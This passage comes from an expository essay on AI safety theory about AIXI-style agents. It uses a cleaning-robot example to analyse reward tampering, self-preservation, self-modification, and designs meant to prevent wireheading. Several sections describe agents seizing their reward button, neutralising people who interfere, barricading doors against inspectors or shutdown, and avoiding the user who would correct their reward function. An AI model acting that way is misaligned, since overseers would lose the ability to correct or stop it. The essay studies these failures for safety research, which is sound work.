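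Later in the dialogue, AIXI gets more data and learns about the people who press the reward button. Bensinger expects it to conclude, again correctly, that the best policy is to seize the button and neutralise anyone who might interfere. So the same agent may both drop an anvil on its own head and take over its reward channel. Yudkowsky had already written in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that a competent reader of AIXI's equations should foresee both.

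The failures are compatible because they involve different facts. The table lists four facts about the office and whether a program in AIXI's hypothesis class can represent each one.

| Fact | Can a program represent it? |
|---|---|
| When nobody's hand is near the punishment button, no punishment comes. | Yes |
| When the robot's arm presses the reward button, the reward is 1. | Yes |
| After an anvil hits the grey box, every reward is 0. | Yes |
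| The grey box computes the robot's choices, and a damaged box would choose differently. | No |

To seize the button, AIXI needs only the beliefs in the first two rows. It can also hold the belief in the third row, which is enough to keep it away from the anvil, but the fourth row would have given it a reason to expect the third before the anvil fell. Bensinger says in the comments that AIXI could find out how such a box works and even improve it, while treating it as a tool like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot. He describes this as a gap between physical and indexical hypotheses. AIXI can consider every way the world might be, but not every way it might be located in that world. It can still tell which file matters for its reward without knowing which box is AIXI.

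Bensinger argued in an earlier essay that dropping the anvil is a mistake by AIXI's own standard, because it loses reward, whereas taking over the reward channel gains reward and is a mistake only by the standard of the people who wanted the floor cleaned. AIXI's inability to represent its own hardware makes it worse at getting reward in one kind of situation, but does not make it prefer to earn reward by doing the intended task.

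Xia's training also shows how the two failures can make each other worse. It protects AIXI's hardware by using the reward channel to punish AIXI for approaching cliffs and anvils. This works only while AIXI believes that the cliffs and anvils themselves cause the punishments. AIXI can discover that the punishments come from a button, and it then loses its only reason to avoid those dangers.

### Which one happens first

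The sceptic can still argue that a robot may wreck itself before it learns to interfere with its reward. A robot that smashes its processor in its first week cannot tape over a lens in its second. Suppose that each day the robot has a 1% chance of wrecking itself and a 2% chance of finding out how to use a link in its reward chain, and that the two never happen on the same day. The chance that it finds the link first is 2/(2 + 1), or about two thirds. If the rates were swapped, it would be one third. Nobody has measured such rates for a real system, so a judge cannot get a reliable number from this argument.

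The timing will probably favour the link. People who build an expensive robot want it to survive, so they will put its processor in a strong case and keep the robot away from cliffs. These precautions make an early accident less likely and give the robot more time to learn about cameras and files.

The other reason is that rewards in this example cannot exceed 1 per minute. The robot that earned 0.5 dropped the anvil because some of its hypotheses predicted a reward of 0.8. A robot that has taped over the lens already receives 1 every minute, so it has nothing to gain from experimenting on its own hardware. If it assigns even a small probability to losing reward, it leaves the anvil alone. Successful interference with the reward therefore removes the incentive behind the anvil problem. Some risk remains if the robot's control of the link is imperfect. If people keep coming in to take the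 photograph down, a robot that doesn't know what its casing is for might pull the casing apart to barricade the door.

### Replies from people who work on AIXI

Bensinger published anonymous comments from three AIXI researchers on the earlier of his two essays and a draft of the later one. One of them rejected the idea that AIXI has a special problem with death. This researcher argued that receiving no more observations is in practice the same as receiving a fixed observation, such as "black", with a fixed reward, which can be the worst one possible. AIXI already considers that future because it considers all computable futures. It might not learn that anvils are bad until one has landed on it, but the researcher said that this is true of any learning agent, including people, and "does not depend on knowing one's own algorithm".

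The researcher also considered changes to the robot's body. Suppose that from step 718 onwards, the command that used to move the left arm moves the right arm. AIXI still believes it gave the same command but sees a different arm move, so it can learn the change like any other fact about a computable environment. The researcher agreed with Bensinger that AIXI might learn to hack its reward signal, "like humans doing drugs". Designers could prevent this at first by punishing early attempts and deceiving the agent, much as parents manage children, but doing so over long periods might be very hard.

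Another of the three, quoted in the comments on *The Problem with AIXI*, expected no trouble of this kind until AIXI was far more intelligent than humans. An AIXI with a body can observe parts of that body and build a model good enough for thinking about changes to it. It can never model itself perfectly, but its approximations will keep improving, and people don't understand themselves perfectly either.

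Hutter explained where such a model would come from in a reply that Cole Wyeth summarised in the same thread. Just as a person writing on paper can see the words and the hand holding the pen, an agent with a camera sees the results of its actions and has to predict them along with everything else it sees. To predict them well, it will model most of its hardware, including its arms and wheels, but perhaps not the part that produces and stores its actions.

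That exception is the part under the anvil, so the reply doesn't fully remove the problem. A case from the comments comes closer. One reader imagined an AIXI running on several machines that share data from different places. When one machine breaks, the agent can no longer see or act in that place. After a few such losses, and before the last machine was at risk, it could predict well enough how losing a machine affects its rewards. A single robot has no spare machines, but it can still lose a wheel or a sensor and learn something from that.

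Hutter has also pointed out that people believed for centuries in a soul separate from the body and did not destroy their bodies. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people also feel pain, which discourages them from damaging their bodies long before the damage becomes fatal. Engineers could give a robot pain signals by subtracting from its reward whenever a sensor in its casing registered a blow. These signals would work even when no trainer was there to intervene. But the sensor would also be part of the system that produces the reward, and a robot that found it could unplug the sensor would have a reason to do so.

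Bensinger wrote that his criticism would be very wrong if AIXI started without a conception of death but eventually arrived at one. He and the specialists disagree about whether AIXI could learn enough to look after its hardware, but they hardly disagree about the reward channel. Neither side suggests that AIXI's ignorance would stop it from learning about a button.

### Brain damage as corrupted actions

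Wyeth and Hutter argued for some time about whether AIXI would infer from experiments on its hardware that its thinking was physical. They traced the disagreement to a gap in the definition of AIXI. The formula determines what AIXI does after any history it could have produced, but not after a history containing actions it would not have chosen, as happens when someone has interfered with its processor.

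The usual way to fill the gap is to accept the recorded actions and plan as well as possible from there. Wyeth compares this to watching a friend play a video game badly and then taking over the controller. You learn nothing about the rules of the game from the friend's choice of bad moves. An AIXI defined in this way attributes every effect of a damaged processor to the friend. It never learns that disturbing its hardware causes bad actions, however often engineers do it.

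Wyeth's off-policy AIXI ignores the recorded actions. It looks only at the percepts and works out, step by step, what it would have done:

$$a^*_t = \pi(a^*_1 e_1 \dots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1})$$

Here π is AIXI's rule for choosing actions, *e* is a percept, and *a*\* is the action that AIXI would have chosen at each step. Each *a*\* depends on the earlier *a*\* actions, not on the processor's actual outputs.

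Suppose engineers sometimes hold a magnet against the robot's processor, and the magnet turns the choice "sweep" into the command "mop".

| Minute | Magnet | Recomputed choice | Recorded command | What the robot's camera shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Sweep | Sweep | Sweeping |
| 2 | Yes | Sweep | Mop | Mopping |
| 3 | No | Sweep | Sweep | Sweeping |
| 4 | Yes | Sweep | Mop | Mopping |

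An ordinary robot compares the recorded command with the picture. The two always match, so it has nothing to explain. The off-policy robot compares its recomputed choice with the picture, and these differ whenever the magnet is there. It learns that magnets near the grey box cause its choices to be carried out incorrectly. With enough knowledge of physics, it can then predict that an anvil on the grey box would do this permanently.

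Wyeth proved an equivalence that makes this precise. Let *f* be a rule that may replace each chosen action by another, perhaps at random, and let μ be the true environment. Let μ*f* be a modified environment with the replacement built in, so that it receives the chosen action, applies *f* to it and then behaves like μ. The theorem implies

$$V(\text{off-policy AIXI corrupted by } f,\ \text{in } \mu) = V(\text{uncorrupted AIXI, in } \mu_f)$$

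where *V* is the expected total reward. For example, suppose that sweeping brings a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and mopping with probability 0.3, and that one choice in five to sweep comes out as mopping. The corrupted robot that chooses to sweep expects 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 per minute. A robot with a healthy processor expects the same 0.78 in an office where the order "sweep" succeeds 78% of the time. The off-policy robot can treat its damaged processor as a feature of the office and lose nothing by it.

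The theorem guarantees that the two values are equal, but not that they are high. If the magnet stays on permanently and every choice comes out as "stand still", both robots earn nothing. The equality isn't special to AIXI, since a version of it holds for any deterministic rule for choosing actions, good or bad. The theorem also assumes that the recomputation is always correct, so it doesn't cover a magnet that scrambles the robot's memory of its percepts.

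Wyeth argues separately, and less formally, that off-policy AIXI would avoid the anvil. He assumes that engineers first show the agent how the world works and disturb its processor in harmless ways. The agent should then give substantial weight to environments like μ*f*, where a heavy blow to the box causes permanent corruption and perhaps a reward of 0 forever. The agent learns that physical events can come between its choices and their effects, but Wyeth is explicit that it never comes to believe the choices themselves depend on its brain.

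If Wyeth is right, an agent can protect its own processor without representing it as its own. This is a second problem for the sceptic, because the repair does not change the reward channel. An off-policy robot would expect less reward if its processor were damaged and more if a photograph covered the lens, so it would protect the processor and cover the lens. The repaired robot is a bigger concern for the people responsible for the reward than one that might crush itself.

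### When an agent predicts its own actions

A more direct remedy is to let the agent explain its own actions with the same hypotheses that explain its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter studied the simplest version, which they call joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given and uses each hypothesis to predict only the percepts that follow. In joint AIXI, each hypothesis predicts the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so a hypothesis gains weight by predicting the agent's actions as well as its percepts.

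They tested the idea in a very simple environment. The agent's only actions are 0 and 1, it observes nothing, and its reward at each step is a copy of its action. The reward channel is also about as simple as possible, a switch that the agent sets to the reward it wants.

Ordinary AIXI can make only a limited number of mistakes about this switch. Suppose, for illustration, that the copying environment has a weight of 2⁻²⁰. That environment predicts every reward with certainty, so the probability AIXI assigns to the whole sequence of rewards never drops below 2⁻²⁰, whatever actions led to it. Each time AIXI assigns the correct reward a probability of one half or less, the probability of the whole sequence at least halves, so this can happen at most 20 times, however long AIXI runs.

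Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. Suppose there are only two hypotheses. Hypothesis 1 predicts each reward perfectly but gives each action a probability of 0.5. Hypothesis 2 gives the correct action a probability of 0.99 but the correct reward a probability of only 0.6. At each step, the first gives the action and reward a joint probability of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the second gives them 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594. After 50 steps, the odds have moved by a factor of more than 5,000 in favour of the hypothesis that is worse at predicting rewards.

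This particular failure would disappear with joint AIXI's full range of hypotheses, because a third hypothesis would combine the good predictions of actions with the perfect predictions of rewards. But Wyeth and Hutter adapted an earlier result to show that even the full range fails on some sequences of actions, which must be uncomputable. Along such a sequence, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the whole run of copied rewards falls towards zero. They treat the actions as if an adversary had chosen them, because the agent's actions come from a process outside its own hypotheses and they could find no useful guarantee about what those actions would be.

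Solomonoff normalization, a small change to the predictions, restores learning in many cases. Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, and normalization divides each probability by their sum. For example, if Joint AIXI gives 0.54 to a reward of 1 and 0.06 to a reward of 0, the normalized probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Wyeth and Hutter proved that with normalization, the probability of the correct percept approaches 1 in any deterministic environment of their class, including the copying environment, even if an adversary picks the actions. They doubt that the result extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

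The agent that leaves itself out of its hypotheses has the stronger guarantee of learning what the switch does, so lacking a self-model is no handicap for this kind of knowledge. This does not show that modelling itself makes an agent bad at finding its reward channel. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions, and it may never produce one of the sequences on which its predictions fail. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments. Their results also concern prediction, and an agent needs only one good prediction about a switch to start using it.

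### Agents that appear in their own hypotheses

Other designs include the agent in its own model without joint AIXI's difficulty. AIXI is uncomputable, so it can't be one of its own hypotheses, and *Reflective Oracles* (2015) introduced a way around this. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer by itself, and a reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle.

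A paradox seems possible here, because a program could ask the oracle whether its own output is more likely to be 1 than 0, and then do the opposite of the answer. A reflective oracle avoids this by answering at random. If it says "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and the rules allow either answer.

In reflective AIXI, both the agent and its hypotheses may consult such an oracle, so a hypothesis can contain a full copy of the agent. Wyeth and Hutter think well of this approach, partly because an ordinary algorithm can approximate a reflective oracle ever more closely if it runs for long enough. But they see a serious limitation in that the agent still has unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

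Self-AIXI holds hypotheses about how it will act, plans only one step ahead, and relies on its predictions of its own behaviour for everything after that. An agent like this can expect to make mistakes tomorrow, whereas AIXI plans as if it won't, because its formula takes the maximum over every future action. Orseau and Ring had already gone further in 2012, with a model in which the agent is, at the extreme, just a set of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model captures all the problems of being embedded, but find that it assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

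*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines several of these ideas. Its agents have hypotheses about whole universes, which include the agent's own policy and learning as well as its surroundings. They predict their own actions along with their percepts, and reflective oracles ensure that the true universe is among their hypotheses. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still considers it a shortcoming of the theory that AIXI cannot see itself as embedded in its environment, and treats this framework as a recent answer.

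All of these designs leave the reward within the agent's reach. Their agents still choose actions by the reward they expect, so a correct belief about a lens or a file is as useful to them as it is to AIXI. Including the agent in its own model can even add new ways to interfere.

Embedded agents reason differently from ordinary agents about agents similar to themselves. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of one program each choose whether to cooperate. An ordinary agent defects because defecting gives it a higher payoff whatever the other copy does. An embedded agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, so it cooperates.

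The same structure could arise in the office if two identical robots could each reach only the camera that feeds the other's reward. Suppose a robot gets 0.5 per minute from work, or 1 if its camera is taped over, and loses 0.1 if it tapes over the other's camera. If this lasted only one minute, AIXI would not give up the 0.1, because it treats the other robot as part of the environment and its own taping cannot cause the other to tape. A robot that regards the other as a copy of itself would tape, because it expects the other to do the same, giving it 0.9 if it tapes and 0.5 if it doesn't.

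## Identifying the interventions that do need self-knowledge

A photograph over the lens raises the robot's reward only while the photograph stays up and the robot keeps running. An inspector might take the photograph down or switch the robot off, and a robot that plans 100 minutes ahead loses most of its reward if either happens early. Keeping the reward high is a separate task from raising it, and looks more likely to need self-knowledge, because a robot can hardly protect itself without some idea of what would stop it from running.

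Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a small example in which the two tasks conflict. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time it is chosen there is an even chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. A reward at step *t* has weight 2⁻ᵗ. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and always choosing action 2 is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the agent does better with action 1, despite its smaller reward.

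### Ten minutes spent on a barricade

With invented numbers, the same trade-off arises in the office. The robot has taped over its lens, receives a reward of 1 every minute and plans over 100 minutes. Each minute there is a 5% chance that something destroys it before that minute's reward arrives. To collect the reward for minute *t*, it has to survive *t* minutes, so if it does nothing about the danger it expects

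$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} 0.95^t = 0.95 \times \frac{1 - 0.95^{100}}{0.05} \approx 18.9$$

The robot could instead spend the first 10 minutes barricading the door. It gets no reward while it works, and the danger lasts until the barricade is finished. The robot survives those 10 minutes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6, and then collects 90 rewards. Its expected total is about 53.9, nearly three times as much.

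The barricade would still be worth building if it took 26 minutes. If it takes 10 minutes, it is worth building at any risk between about 0.3% and 31% per minute. At higher risks, the robot is too unlikely to survive until the barricade is finished. A robot that earned 0.5 a minute by honest sweeping would make the same choice, because its total rewards with and without the barricade would both halve. So barricading is not a sign that a robot has interfered with its reward, though a robot that has interfered has more to lose.

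The calculation uses three beliefs: a taped lens brings a reward of 1, each minute there is a 5% chance that rewards stop for good, and a barricade removes that chance. The robot can hold all three without knowing that it has a processor. If it wrongly thought the danger was to a cable in the wall, both totals would be unchanged and it would still build the barricade.

### Agents that read their own program

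Ring and Orseau studied survival in agents that know much more about themselves. In the companion to their delusion-box paper, Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, let an agent modify its own code while the environment could only read the agent's description. The second half of the delusion-box paper lets the environment write the code too. At each step, the agent sends out a program for the box, an ordinary action and a new description of itself. The environment returns an ordinary percept *o″* and the program *c* that will choose the next action, which may or may not be the one the agent asked for. The value of an action is now

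$$v_t(h,a) = \sum_{o'',\,c} \rho(o'', c \mid ha)\,\big[\,w(t,|h'|)\,u(h') + v_t(h',\, c(h'))\,\big]$$

where *h*′ is the history *h* extended by the action and what came back. The equations for the simpler agents took the maximum over the next action, as if the agent would always be there to choose the best one. Here the next action is *c*(*h*′), which is whatever the program then in place would choose.

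This agent observes its full program text at every step. For each action, it assigns a probability to every program it might have next, and it can work out what any of those programs would do. It therefore models its own code, but not any hardware. The program runs on an infinitely fast device outside the environment, which nothing in the environment can damage. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, later removed this device, so that the environment performs all the agent's computations.

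Ring and Orseau also define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step where its program is still the original one and 0 otherwise. Their Statement 6 is that the optimal reward-seeking agent with a delusion box is equivalent to the optimal survival agent, under these conditions:

- Only two programs are possible, the original and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action, keeps itself in place and makes the box output 0.
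- The box can change the reward while passing on everything the inner environment sends, including the true reward, as ordinary information.
- The agent already knows its true environment.

The two agents look equally far ahead, so Ring and Orseau only have to compare the agents' utilities. While the original program is running, it sets the box to give a reward of 1, the highest possible. Once the simpleton replaces it, the box gives 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original program is running, which is also when the survival agent gets its utility. If the simpleton takes over after step 30 of 100 and never leaves, both agents score 30.

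Ring and Orseau define survival by the program the agent has at the end of a step, but the argument uses the program it had at the start. This inconsistency matters little because the two counts can differ only at the last step before the horizon. Ring and Orseau also show the equivalence only for the optimal agent, and consider it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would come to behave the same way.

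The second condition lets the reward-seeking agent watch for threats while it collects its false reward. A prediction-seeking agent blinds itself by using the box, so it faces what Ring and Orseau call a "cruel dilemma", because watching for danger causes prediction errors. A goal-seeking agent might first find safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to stay intelligent, but survival alone doesn't satisfy it.

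### Guarding the reward or guarding the program

Statement 6 depends heavily on what the simpleton does with the box. If the simpleton left the box set to 1, the agent's percepts would still contain a reward of 1 after the program had changed, and the equation would count those rewards, so the agent would have no reason to protect its program. Something like this could happen in the office, because a photograph stays on the lens when an engineer replaces the robot's software.

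In the Simpleton Gambit, the companion paper's best-known thought experiment, an agent is offered a higher reward than it could get in any other way. In return, it must change itself so that it can only take some default action (LessWrong, *Simpleton Gambit*). An agent that maximises utility accepts. If it was wrong about the offer, it ends up with very little, because it can no longer act to recover.

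The reward-seeking agent therefore protects its program only as far as its reward depends on the program. Under the conditions of Statement 6, the only thing the agent learns from reading its program that affects its choices is whether future rewards will be 1 or 0. An agent that had never seen its code could avoid the same events if it believed that rewards of 0 would follow them.

An agent that tries to survive can also become too cautious. In another of Ring and Orseau's arguments, the survival agent considers an environment that deletes its program for one step whenever it takes action 0, then restores it. Once the agent gives this environment enough probability, it never takes action 0 again, so it doesn't find out if the danger later disappears. A robot that avoided the corridor for this reason might never learn that the corridor was safe.

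### Missing probability as an estimate of death

AIXI cannot read its own code, but it may still have something that works as an estimate of its own death. Its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1, because some programs in its hypothesis class run forever without producing another percept and no algorithm can weed them all out. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies:

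$$L(h a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h a)$$

Here ν(*e* | *ha*) is the probability of percept *e* after history *h* and action *a*. If AIXI gives 0.60 to a percept with reward 1 and 0.35 to one with reward 0, the remaining 0.05 is its estimate of the probability of death at that step. Death here means that the agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. The actions stop when the percepts do, because AIXI needs a new percept before it can choose a new action.

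They then compare this with a more familiar model, in which death is a state the agent can never leave and where it receives the same percept and a reward of 0 forever. In the example, the expected reward for the next step is 0.60 × 1 + 0.35 × 0 = 0.60. Adding a death percept with probability 0.05 and reward 0 leaves the sum at 0.60. The same holds at every later step, so they prove that every policy has the same value under both models.

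Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without explicitly representing it. AIXI's formula has no term for death or for a processor. If its probabilities summed to 0.95 each minute until it finished a barricade, and to 1 afterwards, it would build the barricade for the reasons in the earlier calculation.

### How the range of rewards decides the matter

Missing probability adds 0 to the total, so whether death looks bad depends on which numbers the designers assign to rewards. The table shows a robot that can work for 100 minutes or die at once. In the right-hand column, the designers have subtracted 1 from every reward the robot can receive.

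| Choice | Total, rewards from 0 to 1 | Total, rewards from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Work for 100 minutes | 50 | −50 |
| Die at once, with death as missing probability | 0 | 0 |
| Die at once, with death as a state whose reward shifts too | 0 | −100 |

Subtracting a constant from every reward normally changes no choice, as the last row shows. But when death is modeled as missing probability, the robot on the left avoids death and the robot on the right seeks it. Martin and colleagues prove both results for a version of AIXI that knows its environment. With non-negative rewards, it avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death. With negative rewards, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

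They suggest that designers could use this as a tripwire, by building an agent that destroys itself once it is competent enough to do so instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem. The tripwire can also fail if the agent can reach its reward channel. A robot on the lower scale that tapes over its lens gets the maximum reward of 0 every minute, the same value as death, so the tripwire no longer gives it a reason to destroy itself.

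Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability represents death. It might only mean that some hypotheses have stopped making predictions. They say they know of no strong argument that it tends to match a real chance of death, and consider it just as natural to treat it as complete ignorance about what comes next. On this view, AIXI's beliefs correspond to a family of probability distributions, each of which divides the missing 0.05 among possible futures in a different way.

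The change of interpretation does not affect AIXI's choices on the usual reward scale, from 0 to 1. Wyeth and Hutter average rewards with a Choquet integral, a method from the theory of imprecise probability that in effect assigns the missing probability to the worst future, and they recover AIXI's standard value function. On this scale, the worst future brings a reward of 0 at every step, just as death does. On the scale from −1 to 0, the worst future would bring −1 at every step, so an agent that planned for it would no longer favor actions with missing probability.

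### What a long life does to the estimate

The robot's own survival is misleading evidence about the 5% risk in the guarding calculation. Suppose the robot starts out thinking the office is equally likely to be safe or risky, where a risky office carries a 5% chance of destruction each minute. Surviving a minute has probability 0.95 in the risky office and 1 in the safe one, so each minute it survives multiplies the odds of the risky office by 0.95. After 100 minutes, the robot would put the odds at about 169 to 1 against the office being risky, even if it is.

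Martin and colleagues prove in general that AIXI's belief in the true, risky environment never rises relative to its belief in a version of the same environment with the risk removed. If the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of the chance of death on the path it actually follows goes to zero. They explain this as an observation selection effect, because the only event that could count in favour of the risky environment is the agent's own death, and the agent cannot learn from that.

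Having survived so far can therefore lead the robot to stop protecting itself. At the start it builds the barricade, because it expects about 72 if it does and 59 if it doesn't. If it has no materials until 25 uneventful minutes have passed, and it still looks 100 minutes ahead, the barricade is no longer quite worth building, even though the risk hasn't changed. A long quiet history could make a reward-seeking robot careless about its own survival without giving it any reason to doubt that a taped lens works.

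This fading applies only to risks the robot takes. In another of their examples, one action is always safe and the other is a fatal jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, and as long as it doesn't, the hypotheses that jumping is fatal and that it is harmless predict the same percepts. So it can keep believing that the jump would kill it while being sure that it will stay alive.

### When a model of the program changes the choice

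Some decisions do depend on what the agent knows about its own program. In this example, an engineer leaves three software updates within the robot's reach. The robot earns a reward of 0.5 a minute from work and has 100 minutes left. The table compares a planner that takes the maximum over its later actions, as AIXI does, with one that uses Ring and Orseau's equation and predicts what the updated program would choose. The AIXI-like planner has seen no earlier updates, and all the numbers are invented.

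| Option | Planner like AIXI expects | Planner that models its program expects |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present program | 50 | 50 |
| Reward 1 for one minute, after which the new program only stands still | 50.5 | 1 |
| Reward 1 every minute, but the new program only stands still | 100 | 100 |
| One minute without reward, after which the new program chooses better actions and earns 0.8 a minute | 49.5 | 79.2 |

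The planner like AIXI installs the ruinous update in the second row because it assumes it will still choose good actions afterwards. It turns down the update in the last row because it doesn't see that a better program would make better choices. Both planners accept the Simpleton Gambit in the third row, where the reward arrives whatever the new program does, so the robot can predict the reward correctly even if it is wrong about its program.

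A planner like AIXI can partly make up for its lack of self-knowledge through experience. If rewards have risen after each of its last five updates, it can learn to expect a rise after the sixth, just as it could learn that rewards rise after someone oils its wheels. But it couldn't tell a good new update from a bad one by reading it. *The Problem with AIXI* adds that trainers couldn't fix this by rewarding each small step of self-modification, because the agent still wouldn't understand that improving itself changes what it does later.

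An update could also change what the program counts as success. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent's value function anticipates the consequences of self-modification and judges the future by its current utility function. The update in the second row shows the harm when the agent doesn't anticipate those consequences. The other half of the condition matters when an update makes the program count every minute as a success while the actual rewards stay at 0.5. Such an update gains nothing by the robot's current standard but is worth 100 by the new one.

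Modelling one's own program well is also hard. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, study agents that accept a change to themselves only if they can find a proof in its favour. An agent whose reasoning about its successors is too powerful becomes inconsistent and may approve obviously bad changes, while one whose reasoning is too weak can't approve even obviously good ones. A robot deciding whether to tape a photograph to a lens doesn't face these problems.

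A self-model can even help prevent interference. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* describes agents that learn models of their own calculations of future value, and proposes a way to keep them from corrupting the source of their rewards. So a judge should not assume that an agent becomes more likely to interfere as it learns more about itself.

### A scale of self-knowledge

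The interventions can now be put in order of how much they require an agent to know about itself.

| Level | What the agent can predict | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Predicting reward from actions | Which of its own movements tend to bring reward | Repeating a movement that once happened to cover the lens |
| 2. Modelling one link | What reward follows when the link is in a given condition, however that comes about | Blocking a camera by a method it has never tried |
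| 3. Locating its own channel | Which of several similar links feeds its reward | Editing the right score file |
| 4. Knowing what ends its percepts | Which events would stop its percepts or its rewards for good | Guarding hardware and barricading a door |
| 5. Modelling its code and learning | What a changed program would choose, and how rewards change its later behaviour | Choosing between new updates, or improving its own program |

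Levels 1 and 2 require no knowledge of the agent itself. Level 3 requires one fact about the agent's place in the world, though if there is only one file in the building, the robot can edit it with level 2 knowledge alone. Level 4 concerns the agent's future, but it is still a list of events and the rewards that follow them. Only level 5 requires the agent to represent its own computation.

Avoiding damage to the processor is the hardest intervention to assign to a level. A robot needs only level 4 to protect the grey box if it has lost rewards after earlier knocks to the box, or if it expects to lose them because engineers have shown it what magnets do. A robot with no such warning needs level 5, because it must work out that the box produces its choices. The anvil problem concerns this second case. A robot at level 4 may also guard the wrong hardware, because it protects whatever it associates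 with the end of its rewards. It might defend the wall socket and leave its processor exposed.

An agent doesn't have to gain the levels of self-knowledge in order. A robot could know its own learning rule (level 5) without knowing that a camera films the floor (level 2). It could also know that water ends its percepts without knowing where its rewards come from. A judge therefore has to check each level separately for each agent. Evidence that an agent has no model of its code rules out only the interventions in the last row.

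Even these interventions can require less self-knowledge when designers provide a convenient control, like the blue squares in the simulated grids. If a slider on a settings page happens to change the robot's learning rule, and the robot gets more reward after moving it, the robot needs only level 1 to move it again. A judge should look for such controls before concluding that a part of the agent is safe because the agent doesn't understand it.

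## Separating what an agent knows from what it pursues

A robot could know every step of its reward chain, have an arm that reaches all of them, and still not interfere with any. Its knowledge determines which outcomes it can predict, but its choice also depends on how it scores them. The reward it receives is only one possible score. The knowledge-seeking agent, which had no lasting use for the delusion box, scores outcomes differently, though few designers want an agent whose goal is knowledge. Other designs give the agent an ordinary goal, such as a clean floor, and change what it scores.

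### Scoring a model of the office

Hibbard proposed in 2012 that an agent should compute its utility from a learned model of the environment, not directly from its observations. He used his dogs as an example. He could neither see nor hear them, so he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy. Watching a film on television would change what he saw but not his view of the real world, because he knew the film was make-believe.

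An agent of this kind first finds the most probable program *q* that explains its history *h* of actions and observations. Its designers have written a specification, such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent looks for the part of *q* that matches it. It then averages the utility over the possible histories *z* of the program's internal states:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

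If the cleaning robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to the floor being clean, its utility is 0.9. If it has just taped a photograph over the lens in an unswept office, the camera image looks perfect but the utility is close to 0.

One of Hibbard's examples can be adapted to the office with a leaking pipe. The pipe drips in either the east wing or the west wing, and every four minutes its location is redrawn at random with equal odds. Each minute the robot chooses a wing for the next minute, and it scores 1 if the pipe is dripping there. The robot's camera shows the puddle, and a relay lets the robot replace the picture with one of its own.

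In three minutes out of four, the drip is where the robot last saw it. In the fourth, the robot has to guess, so its average score is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.875. If it always sends itself a false picture, it loses track of the drip and is right half the time. The table also includes a robot that scores 1 when its choice agrees with the *picture*.

| What the robot scores | Watches the real picture | Always sends itself a false picture |
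|---|---|---|
| The picture | 0.875 | 1 |
| Its model of the office | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Both robots know what the relay does. In Hibbard's example, the agent learns this during a training period. It overwrites its observation for a step or two, stops, and finds that the old value has come back, so something other than the observation must have stored it. This knowledge gives the robot in the lower row a correct channel model, which it uses to keep its view clear.

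However, that robot has no reason to avoid the relay. It needs to look only once every four minutes and loses nothing by watching a false picture in between. If false pictures saved a little battery power, it would watch them most of the time. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model stops needing observations. He acknowledges that he offers two examples, not a general proof, and that an agent may learn a model in which nothing matches the specification.

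### Letting the present rule judge the future

Demski and Garrabrant consider a reward button built into the agent as a black box, which might even punish attempts to modify it. An agent that maximises the box's output would still have a reason to take control of the box. The problem disappears if the agent runs the outcomes it predicts through the box as it is now, because the unmodified box scores any plan to modify it and gives no reward for the modification. Daniel Dewey described such agents in 2011 and called them observation-utility maximizers.

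Everitt and colleagues call the same principle current-reward-function optimization and trace it to Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines. A standard agent planning at step *k* adds up the rewards that each later version of the reward function will give. The redesigned agent uses the version in force at step *k* throughout:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta^R_t) \quad \text{becomes} \quad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta^R_k)$$

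Suppose a program rates the floor, and the robot could edit the program to rate every floor as clean. Over 100 minutes, a standard robot expects a reward of 100 from the edit and 90 from sweeping. A robot that uses the current program to score the floors it predicts expects 0 from the edit, because the floor stays dirty, and 90 from sweeping. It can know exactly how to make the edit and have no reason to make it. This design needs a rule that the robot can apply to predicted outcomes. If a human rates the floor, the designers would have to write a program to replace the rater or let the robot learn to imitate the rater.

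The rule may also change for good reasons. Everitt and colleagues add a user to their grid of rocks and diamonds. The implemented function at first wrongly rewards rocks, and a visit to the user's tile corrects it. They distinguish two kinds of agent by what each assumes about its own later choices:

- One kind predicts that a corrected function would change its later actions. It avoids the user and gathers rocks, because a corrected successor would stop gathering them.
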